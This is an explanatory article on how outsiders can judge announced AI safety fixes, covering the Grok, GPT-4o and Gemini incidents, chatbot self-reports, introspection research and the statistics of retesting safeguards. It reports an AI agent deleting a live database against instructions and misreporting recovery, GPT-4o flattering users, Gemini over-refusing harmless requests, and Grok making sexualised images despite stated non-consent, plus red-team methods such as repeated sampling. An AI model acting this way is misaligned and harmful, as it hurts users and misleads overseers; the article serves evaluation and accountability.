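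Grok had needed an urgent repair six months earlier, after its account on X posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025 and xAI took it offline. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed "deprecated code" (old code that should no longer have been in use), which made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial (2025), xAI said the faulty update was made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI added that the update had run for 16 hours and that the fault lay outside the language model. It said it had removed the old code and reorganised the whole system, and promised to publish the new system prompt.

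This explanation was specific enough that someone could have checked it. If the fault lay outside the model, the same model should have behaved normally wherever it ran without the faulty code. But nobody could make that comparison once xAI had removed the code. Musk had also promoted a broader update to Grok a few days earlier, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the faulty code was the whole explanation.

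OpenAI's best-documented repair was for sycophancy (excessive agreement), not prohibited content. On Friday 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

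OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this post "relatively thin" but praised the longer one that followed on 2 May. OpenAI said in that second post that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and together the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

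The longer post also explains why OpenAI released the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but OpenAI overruled them. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so they didn't give OpenAI a baseline either. The rollback partly made up for this, because people had already used the old version and knew roughly how it behaved. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test to its release process and said it was still working on further fixes.

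Google made the broadest fix in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating any pictures of people after some were historically inaccurate or offensive. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show people of varied backgrounds without allowing for requests where variety was plainly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests, so Google had to fix over-blocking too.

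Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back but did not guarantee that it would produce no more embarrassing results. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff to expect better launch procedures and evaluations, in a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024). Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people about six months later, starting with paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better test sets and exercises in which testers tried to provoke failures. The restored feature also ran on a new image model, Imagen 3, so a good result in August couldn't show whether Google had corrected the old tuning or replaced the model that had the problem.

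All three companies named a cause, but none published failure rates from before and after the fix. OpenAI gave the fullest account of why its own checks had missed the problem. This account is useful because a company that fixes a product but not its tests can easily release the same fault again.

### Questions for an announcement

Before anyone can test a fix, the company has to answer four questions.

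- *What changed?* "We have strengthened our safeguards" could describe almost any row of the first table. If the company blocked a phrase, a tester should try other wordings. If it moved a threshold, the tester should also send harmless lookalikes, and if it retrained the model, unrelated behaviour needs checking too.
- *Where?* The answer should list the surfaces, account types and countries. It should also name any surface that the company has left alone, because readers will otherwise assume that "Grok" means every version of Grok.
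- *When?* A tester needs the time at which the change finished reaching users, with the time zone. During the day that OpenAI's rollback took, two people could have sent the same message to ChatGPT and reached different versions of the model.
- *Against which failure?* The company should describe the prohibited result, say whether it covers text, pictures or video, and state whether the safeguard missed a plain request, a user got past it with a bypass, or the old rules allowed the content.

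A company has good reason to keep some details private, such as the exact threshold or a list of blocked words, since these would help people get round the fix. It can answer all four questions without revealing them. For example, X could have written (the details here are invented) that since 18:00 GMT on 14 January a new check on finished pictures had stopped Grok's account on X from putting real people in underwear or swimwear. It could have added that the old rules had allowed such pictures, and that the change didn't yet cover videos, grok.com or the phone app. A tester could have used that statement to start checking the fix the same evening.

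## What the chatbot's own statement about a fix is worth

In early January 2026, the most widely quoted assurance that someone was fixing Grok came from Grok's own account on X. News organisations reported it much as they would have reported an announcement by xAI. But the chatbot almost certainly generated the text itself, and it had no access to information about what xAI's engineers were doing.

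### An apology on request

On 1 January, an X user asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The reply expressed deep regret for a picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing, which Grok had made on 28 December. It called the picture a failure in safeguards and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) prints this apology beside Grok's reply to a request for "a defiant non-apology". That reply dismissed the picture as "just pixels" and suggested that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should log off. Other users had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a comic Star Wars character. In *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, Lorenz (2026) also found that some of Grok's replies were remorseful and many others were defiant.

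Grok's account also promised fixes in replies to individual users. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* quotes a reply from 1 January that described "isolated cases" of pictures showing minors in minimal clothing and promised improvements. On 2 January, the account told another user that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The Reuters article *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'*, by Mishra and Sriram, quoted both replies and noted that neither gave further details.

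Reuters asked xAI for comment and received the message "Legacy Media Lies". CTV News asked whether a spokesperson or an AI had written the statement and got the same three words. Lorenz describes the message as an automatic reply to all press emails.

Many outlets nevertheless treated Grok's posts as if a person had responded. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples, including a Newsweek headline that Grok "apologizes" and a CNBC report that Grok was "urgently fixing" the issue. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* calls the first post a "formal apology" and dates it to 28 December, but the copy embedded in the article is dated 1 January.

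CBS News called the replies an "admission". It also quoted Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, who criticised xAI for "saying" that the cases were isolated. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at xAI had said that. A language model had generated the word "isolated" in reply to a stranger, and within a day or so people were attributing it to the company. The description was also badly wrong if CCDH's later estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days is even roughly correct.

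Casey Newton, a technology journalist whom Lorenz quotes, sympathized with reporters who had asked the company for comment, been rebuffed, and had only Grok's reply to print. Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting, according to Techdirt.

In its own statement that weekend, X threatened to suspend people who used Grok to make illegal content, but did not promise to repair Grok. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) quotes the warning from X's Safety account, and The Hitavada's *X To remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users* quotes the same warning from X's Global Government Affairs account. The commitment to a fix appeared only in text that Grok generated, so a reader who confused the two statements would have wrongly attributed it to X.

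Grok's "urgently fixing" reply could have been true, but people reading it had no good reason to believe it. A repair may have been under way, since the companies' lawyers dated the unannounced filter for minors to about two days after the reply. Techdirt wrote on 7 January that there was no evidence anything was changing, which fairly described what outsiders could see at the time. It cited Wired's count of at least 90 pictures of women in swimwear or various stages of undress in under five minutes, but a filter for minors wouldn't have stopped those.

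### Finding the author

Before using a statement as evidence, a reader has to work out who wrote it. This is harder than usual with the Grok account, which has posted both statements from xAI and text generated by the chatbot.

| Author | Example | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | X Safety's post of 14 January 2026 | It comes from a named person or an account that only staff use, and the press office will confirm it |
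| Unclear | The Grok account's formal statements of July 2025 | It stands alone, on an account where a model also posts |
| A model answering a prompt | "Dear Community" and "urgently fixing" | It replies to a user, and a different request produces a different answer |

The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* reports that when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the official Grok account acknowledged "inappropriate posts" and promised to retrain the model. The headline attributes the longer apology that followed to Grok, while The Decoder attributes it to xAI. The Decoder is probably right, since the apology described work on the company's own code. So a reporter who saw another apology on that account six months later had a precedent for thinking that staff had written it.

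The quickest way to check whether a model wrote a post is to look at what the post was replying to. Screenshots often crop this out, and Techdirt complains that most of the coverage never mentioned the request for a heartfelt apology. If the post replies to an ordinary user from an account where a model answers questions, a model probably wrote it. The word "we" isn't evidence against this, because a model trained on corporate statements will write "we" when the context calls for it.

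It also helps to look for information the public didn't already have. xAI's July explanation included the timing of the faulty update, but Grok's January replies gave no such detail. Anybody who had read the news could have written that safeguards had failed, that the material was illegal and that "no system is 100% foolproof". A model can also invent a start time, so specific details are a reason to investigate but don't prove who wrote the statement.

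A third check is to ask the same account for the opposite statement, as the defiant users Techdirt described did. Getting one shows that a model writes the account's replies, but not who wrote a particular standalone post. The company can settle that by confirming or disowning the post. If the company won't answer, a reporter should describe the text as output from Grok and print the request that produced it.

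A statement written by a person can also be false. On 14 January, Musk posted that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok. ForkLog also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13, allegedly made with Grok. Musk's denial was also narrower than the complaints, many of which concerned children in underwear or bikinis. But because he made the statement himself, an investigator could ask him what he had checked and hold him to the answer.

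The company's own statement of the same day was more useful. X Safety announced "technological measures" on the Grok account, worldwide. Futurism notes that a day later reporters found the separate app and website still making nude images of real people. They could find the gap quickly because X Safety had specified where the measures applied. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was careful to say only that X "has said" it had taken measures. It called this a welcome development and said its investigation would continue.

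### The argument against relying on it

The case against a chatbot's assurance has four premises:

1. The model doesn't normally see the company's logs, the filters around it or a record of changes to the product.
2. What the model writes about a repair depends mainly on how someone asks, along with its instructions and training.
3. The model is therefore about as likely to promise a repair when nobody is working on one as when somebody is.
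4. A statement is evidence of a repair only if it is more likely when the repair exists than when it doesn't.

If all four are true, the chatbot's assurance shouldn't change a reader's opinion of whether a repair is under way. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a repair at 30%, and the chatbot answers a sympathetic question with a promise 90% of the time, whether or not a repair is under way. In 1,000 such situations, the chatbot would make 270 promises where a repair was under way and 630 where it wasn't. The chance of a repair, given a promise, is 270 out of 900, which is still 30%.

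Premise 4 is just what evidence means. The other premises have exceptions.

The first premise fails when the company puts information about a repair into the system prompt. Willison recorded an example in July 2025, when Grok 4 had been giving its surname as "Hitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. A model given that text could correctly report that xAI had addressed the problem, but the text is only evidence that xAI tried something. xAI soon added the words "even when asked" to the instruction, which suggests that the first version hadn't been enough. This kind of repair can also make self-reports worse, because the instruction directs the model to its "own knowledge" about its behaviour, which comes mostly from training that ended before any recent change.

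A chatbot with a search tool can find news and company announcements. Mediaite's *Musk's Grok Says It Created Images Of 'Minors In Minimal Clothing'* quotes a reply of 2 January in which Grok cited "recent reports from sources like The Guardian" for the lapses in its safeguards. That reply probably drew on real reporting. However, Lorenz lists The Guardian among the outlets that had quoted Grok as apologising, so Grok may have been citing an article that relied on Grok. If so, the newspaper and the chatbot would not be independent sources.

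If the chatbot's search turns up a genuine company announcement, the reader should open the original and use that as evidence instead of the chatbot's summary. A summary can easily leave out the date or which surface the fix applies to, or turn "we are working on a fix" into "this has been fixed".

Users can also supply the information themselves. heise online's *X fails to intervene* describes a stranger who asked Grok to edit a woman's photograph to show her in a bikini. Grok first denied to her that anyone could make such pictures of real people without their consent. Once someone showed it the picture, it admitted the misconduct. The second answer was correct only because it repeated what was now in the conversation, and it gave the woman no new information because she had already seen the picture.

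Even an AI agent, a model that can run commands and inspect the results, can give a wrong answer about whether a fix will work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by the company Replit when it deleted his live database, after he had told it to change nothing. When he asked about recovery, its answer was that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

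The agent had far more access to Lemkin's system than Grok had to xAI's, but it was still wrong about Replit's own recovery tool, which it had not tried before answering. Its answer was too pessimistic and might have led Lemkin to give up on data he could recover. People tend to distrust a chatbot's reassurance more than its confession, but a confession can be just as uninformed. Access to logs makes a self-report more credible only if the model consulted them, and a user needs to see the log entry or the command's result to know that it did.

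Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised publicly and announced that Replit would keep development databases separate from live ones, a change customers could check.

The second premise also has exceptions. A developer can train or instruct a model to give the same answer about its safeguards however someone asks. Consistency would then reflect the developer's effort and wouldn't show that the answer was right. A hundred identical replies from one model come from the same training and instructions, so they are little better as evidence than one.

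The remaining case is a repair made by retraining the model. Retraining might give the model some information about its own new behaviour, so premise 3 might fail here. Researchers have run experiments on roughly this question.

### What models can report about themselves

People have *privileged access* to some facts about themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to infer it from outward signs. A language model would have privileged access if it could report facts about itself that another model, given the same information, couldn't work out.

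In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second letter of its reply to a request would be. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Training a model on more examples of the other's behavior didn't close the gap.

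Another of their experiments more closely resembles a repair. They retrained GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it any questions about the change, and then asked it to predict its own behaviour again. Its predictions partly followed the change, matching the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The finding is real, but it won't help anyone judge an announced fix. The retrained model was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time. Before Binder and colleagues retrained it, GPT-4o did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer, and the chatbots people use may not have had such training. The method also failed for longer replies, such as when a model had to predict whether its film review would be favourable. Llama's advantage in predicting itself disappeared when the question was whether hints or a doubtful follow-up would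 change its answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This result is much more relevant to safeguards than results on tasks such as predicting the second letter of a word, because giving way to a persistent user resembles a safeguard failure.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubted whether even the positive results showed introspection. Any model resembles itself more than it resembles another model, so it may predict its own behavior better than the other model can, even without introspection. A fairer test would compare it with a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

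Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, for which researchers can read the exact probability that the model gives to any sentence. In one experiment, they used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and the other not. They compared which sentence a model gave the higher probability with which one it chose when asked. The models did well by both methods, but on the harder pairs the two sets of results were only weakly related, with correlations no higher than 0.25 (1 would be a perfect match). More importantly, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better.

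Anthropic took a more direct approach by changing the model's internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which the company summarised in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), describes how researchers recorded the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters. They added this pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the most effective strength and position in the network. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, the production models Anthropic tested never reported an injected thought.

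Given these numbers, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a "yes" is at least six or seven times as likely when the researchers have injected a concept as when they haven't. But the model misses the concept four times in five, so if the chance that one was present started at 50%, a "no" would lower it only to about 44%. A chatbot's statement that it detects nothing wrong with itself would therefore be poor evidence, even if the chatbot had this ability. Anthropic calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may make up details about how an injected thought feels.

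The most relevant experiment, in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), used 300 requests on ten sensitive subjects, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, plus two rewordings of each. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a new conversation.

| Model | Correct predictions, all requests | Requests it usually answered but sometimes refused | Requests it usually refused but sometimes answered |
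|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The scores in the first column are high partly because most of the requests were easy to predict. Gondil didn't ask other models to make the same predictions, so we can't tell directly how much of the score came from self-knowledge. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm and reports refusal rates of 0.3% at the third level and 57% at the fourth. If models also answered nearly everything below the third level and refused nearly everything at the fifth, then by a rough calculation, guessing "answer" for the first three levels and "refuse" for the other two would be right about 93% of the time, a score that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly beat.

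Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 wrong predictions, and in 60 of them it predicted a refusal and then answered the request. Errors in that direction would make a broken safeguard look repaired. GPT-5.2's errors ran about equally in both directions, but it gave 80% of its wrong predictions the highest possible confidence score, so a user can't pick out the bad predictions by asking the model how sure it is.

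Models are also bad at explaining their own behaviour, and "lapses in safeguards" was such an explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2023 experiment in which every example in a multiple-choice test listed the correct answer first. Models began to favour the first option, but when asked why, they usually gave plausible arguments for it and didn't mention the pattern. The survey calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states "mixed", which seems right. Models can sometimes report on those states, but nobody has shown that they can do it reliably enough to confirm a repair.

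### A filter leaves nothing to look inward at

Even if the doubts about these experiments are mistaken and a future model can describe everything that happens inside it, its description still wouldn't show a user whether a filter had improved.

Suppose a company lowers the threshold of the classifier that checks finished pictures from 0.7 to 0.5 at noon. A user asks the chatbot at 11:59 whether the picture filter works properly, and asks again in a new conversation at 12:01. The model has the same network, instructions and question both times, because the threshold is in a separate program that runs only after a picture exists. The model will therefore give the same range of answers with the same probabilities, and even perfect introspection could not detect the change.

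In Anthropic's study, a self-report counts as introspection only if it depends on the thing it describes, so that a change in that thing would change the report. A model's statement about a filter can't meet this condition if the filter has no influence on the model.

A similar problem arises with *temperature*, a setting outside the network that controls how randomly the system picks each word. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes evidence that a second model, shown the same prompt and the resulting text, could infer the setting as accurately as the model that wrote the text. The first model could rely only on the setting's visible effects, and a chatbot usually can't see even the effects of a filter on finished pictures.

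Most common fixes, such as blocking a phrase, moving a threshold, adding a classifier or restricting accounts, change software around the model. These changes can leave traces in the model's input. If a company switches off image editing, the editing tool may disappear from the list in the model's instructions, and a blocked picture may produce an error message in the conversation. The model could then correctly report that the tool is missing or that the system blocked one request, but not how many other requests got through.

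Even after retraining, which does change the model, testing the chatbot is simpler than asking it whether the fix worked. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know what a model would do in some situation can put it in that situation and look.

### Who answers for the words

A chatbot's statement can have legal consequences for the company even if it is poor evidence about a repair. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024.

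After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after the journey. When Moffatt applied after flying, Air Canada refused him the reduced rate. He took the case to a tribunal, where Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

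The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it depended on facts that may not apply to Grok's posts. Moffatt was a customer, the airline owed him reasonable care, and he lost money because he reasonably relied on what he read. Somebody who only saw Grok's promise of a fix on X would have trouble showing a similar loss. A woman who left her photographs online because a chatbot assured her that strangers could no longer alter them might have a stronger case, but she would still have to prove that the assurance influenced her.

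The ruling makes the company responsible for what its chatbot says, but it gives no reason to believe the chatbot. Moffatt won because the chatbot had told him something false. Likewise, xAI may be liable for what Grok posts, but that wouldn't show that the posts reflect what xAI knows. A company would do better to stop its chatbot from making promises about repairs, or to give it accurate information to pass on.

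### Passing on a signed notice

There is a good case for letting a chatbot relay a company notice about a fix, because people ask the chatbot they are already using. The woman in heise online's report asked Grok about pictures of herself, which she was more likely to do than search for a post by X's Safety account. A chatbot that refused to discuss its safeguards would avoid false promises but leave her without information that the company could easily provide.

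The notice would have to be a fixed text signed by a responsible member of staff. It should include the same details as any other announcement of a fix: what changed, where, when and which failure the change was meant to fix. When a user asks about the problem, the app should display that text unchanged, in a panel that the model can't write to, with a link to an identical copy on the company's website.

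The separate panel matters because models paraphrase. If the notice were only in the system prompt, the model might shorten "Grok's account on X no longer edits pictures of real people into swimwear" to "Grok no longer does this", dropping the limit that a reader most needs. A user could also have the model write a fake notice and share a screenshot of it. A digital signature would help people detect fakes. The company would use a secret key to compute a code from the exact wording, and anybody could check the wording and code with the company's public key. The check would fail if even one word had changed. Few people would run it, but journalists and regulators could.

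A company that links to a notice about a fix should also stop the chatbot from adding its own account of the fix, which could contradict the notice. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer while linking to the correct policy, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

The main objection is that an official-looking panel would make a weak claim more persuasive. Companies like to publish reassurance, and lawyers worried about liability might reduce every notice to "we have strengthened our safeguards". Notices can also go out of date when a model update breaks a fix, so each one needs an expiry date and someone at the company responsible for withdrawing it early if the failure returns.

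Having the chatbot relay a signed notice from the company is still better than having it generate its own answer, if the notice is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong. The signature would show who made the claim and when. A woman asking whether strangers can still use the chatbot to undress her in a photograph would learn that the company says it has blocked this on one surface, such as its app, since a stated time, and that it makes no such claim about the others.

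## Repeating the test: how many trials, and what a lower rate shows

Once a company has announced what it changed and when, anyone can send the chatbot the same kind of request again. The result can be hard to interpret, because a chatbot may refuse a request once and carry it out a minute later. A lower failure rate after a fix could be due to a better safeguard or to chance, and testers often run too few trials to tell which.

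### The Reuters tests of Grok

The best public example is a pair of tests that Reuters published in February 2026. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the US and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed to Grok and asked it to show the person in the photo in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They ran one batch of prompts on 14–16 January and another on 27–28 January.

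The reporters used only photos of themselves, so they didn't sexualise anyone outside the team. They falsely told Grok that the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't agreed to the edit. Some prompts added that the person was shy about their body or had survived abuse, or that the sender wanted to humiliate them. These warnings gave Grok information about consent that a photo doesn't contain. They also make the test a poor guide to ordinary use, since few people who want such a picture would say that the person in it objects.

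Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the 55 prompts in the first batch and 29 of the 43 in the second. In the first batch, 31 of the 45 images came after a warning that the person was especially vulnerable. Reuters doesn't say how many prompts carried that warning, so the exact failure rate for them is unknown. But it was at least 76%, because only ten prompts in the first batch didn't produce a sexualised image, and even if all ten carried the warning, Grok failed on 31 of 41.

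The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all declined. They never asked any chatbot for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which might have broken American law, so the tests don't measure safeguards against such requests.

The first batch began on the day X announced its block on Grok's public account, so it isn't a baseline for that block. But the two batches happen to come before and after the 20 January change to Grok inside X and on its website, which makes them the closest thing to an outside test of that change.

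### A fall of 14 points

The failure rate fell from 82% to 67%, a drop of 14 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates. For two independent batches, the 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂), where *p* is the failure rate in each batch and *n* is the number of prompts. Here the margin is about 17 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 32.

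If nothing about Grok had changed, two batches of this size would still differ by at least 14 points about one time in ten, so the drop is weak evidence of an improvement. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Reuters couldn't determine whether the lower rate reflected changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness. X and xAI didn't answer questions about what they had changed.

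The second batch is much better evidence that the problem persisted. Taken alone, 29 failures in 43 prompts suggest a true failure rate between 53% and 81% for requests like these, so no larger sample is needed to show that the safeguard isn't working. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June, though the images may have been made much earlier.

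A tester can work out beforehand how many prompts a comparison needs. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) sets out the standard method for language models. The tester picks the smallest change worth detecting and the chance of detecting it (the *power*, usually 80%). For two batches of independent prompts, each batch needs about 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*² prompts, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two batches and *d* is the difference between them.

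| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Prompts needed in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 67% | about 140 |
| 80% | 40% | about 20 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

With 55 prompts in the first test and 43 in the second, Reuters had a 37% chance of detecting a real fall of 14 percentage points. It could reliably have detected a fall of about 26 points, to 56%. The reporters set out to learn whether Grok still made these pictures, and they needed far fewer prompts for that.

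The last two rows of the table show why it is hard to check improvements to a safeguard that already works fairly well. Halving a 2% failure rate is a real achievement, but an outsider would need thousands of prompts to confirm it.

### Ninety-eight prompts from nine people

All these calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial, but only nine people wrote them. A reporter who finds a wording that works will probably use something like it again, perhaps with the same photo. Some prompts were also follow-ups. One reporter in London sent several requests about the same colleague, each crueller than the last, and Grok carried out all of them. Several successes in one chat are weaker evidence than the same number in separate chats.

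As in Cisco's tests, such grouping reduces the effective sample size, at worst to nine for the first batch. A common approximation divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of prompts from each person and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same person. With about six prompts per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the first batch counts as about 27 independent prompts and the second as about 24. Plausible changes then range from a rise of 9 points to a fall of 38.

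The correction can be larger than this. Miller reanalysed results from a reading test that asked many questions about each passage and found that the true margin of error was three times the usual estimate.

Using the same people twice can also make a comparison more precise, if they send the same prompts both times. Suppose a tester sends the same 100 prompts before and after a fix, and failures fall from 82 to 68. Treating the batches as unrelated gives a fall of between 2 and 26 percentage points. But suppose the records show that 16 prompts stopped working, 2 started working and the other 82 gave the same result both times. Comparing each prompt with itself narrows the range to between 6 and 22 points, because prompts that always work, or never do, no longer add noise.

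Reuters published totals, not results for each prompt, and its second batch was smaller than its first, so readers can't make this comparison. Testers who keep the full record can make it with *evalci* (2026), a Python library that does the calculations for paired prompts and for prompts that come in groups.

### When nothing fails

Suppose X had announced another fix in February and a third batch of 43 prompts had produced no sexualised pictures. If Grok's true failure rate were 7%, 43 independent trials would still produce none about 4% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, this result therefore couldn't rule out a failure rate just under 7%.

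Dividing 3 by *n* gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible failure rate after *n* clean trials. The table also shows what that rate would mean for a chatbot that receives a million relevant requests a day (an invented figure) and for one user who tries 100 times.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million requests | Chance that a user succeeds within 100 tries |
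|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7% | about 70,000 | over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But supporting a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests fail takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even then the chatbot could be producing 100 prohibited pictures a day.

Few outsiders could run such a test. At ten seconds a picture, one person would need 83 hours just to look at the results. Software could check the pictures instead, but with failures this rare, most of the pictures it flagged would probably be false alarms, and people who checked only those pictures wouldn't see the failures it had missed. The company has the computers to run such a test, and it should report the number of trials behind any claim about very rare failures.

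The same arithmetic applies to the rival chatbots. If Reuters sent all 98 of its prompts to each of them, the clean results would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and only for requests like these. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises a Wired report from a few weeks earlier that found users had made such pictures with Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. Reuters did show that the rivals were much safer than Grok on its prompts, because chance can't explain the difference between Grok's 45 failures in 55 and the rivals' none.

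### One try or a hundred

The last column of the table assumes that tries are independent. At a 1% failure rate, that gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Real requests differ in how often they get past the safeguards, so two chatbots with the same 1% failure rate can fail in different ways. In one, every prohibited request might work one time in a hundred. In the other, 1% of requests might work every time and the rest never. The first would eventually give nearly any persistent user what they asked for, while the second would give most of them nothing unless they changed the request. A tester who sends each prompt once would get about the same score for both.

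In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to a small version of Llama 2, an old open-weight model from Meta. The model refused all 50 when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one answer that a grading model judged harmful. If every request had the same chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, a chance of 0.7% would produce that result.

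The experiment shows that one refusal proves little, but the 50% is only a rough estimate. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated, and nobody had checked how accurate the grading model was in this setup. Searching 100 answers for a harmful one also gives a grader 100 chances to make a mistake.

A failure rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for fairly comparing the success rates of attacks. The rates must estimate the same thing, and the method must measure that thing accurately. One well-known study did not meet the first condition. It reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack's rate was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older attack's rate was based on a single answer. With 392 tries, a request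 that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

A company could make the same mistake when it announces a fix. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguard on each try. If the company's first test allows ten tries per request and its retest allows one, the reported failure rate will fall from 65% to 10% even though the safeguard hasn't improved.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that an average failure rate can hide a change in how failures are spread across requests. They took 100 harmful requests and collected 49 answers to each from Llama 2 models under each of 49 settings. The share of answers judged harmful stayed near 20% under most settings. But as they increased the randomness of the answers, more requests produced at least one harmful answer in 49. Failures had become less common for some requests and possible for many others. A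 tester should therefore publish both the share of all tries that failed and the share of requests that failed at least once in a stated number of tries.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) recommends running each prompt ten times when a test varies the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), and fewer times when the temperature is low and fixed. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying both the temperature and the random starting point. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got different results on different runs, such as a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. For one model, a single run matched the overall verdict from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time.

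Ten runs are a sensible default for a consumer chatbot, whose temperature a tester usually can't see. But Larsen chose that number to get the overall verdict right, not to find occasional failures. If a prompt gets past the safeguard one time in 20, ten runs would show no failures about 60% of the time.

Repeating prompts can't replace writing more of them, because repeats reduce only the noise within each prompt. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions the tester chose. A hundred prompts sent ten times each would therefore be a better test than ten prompts sent a hundred times each.

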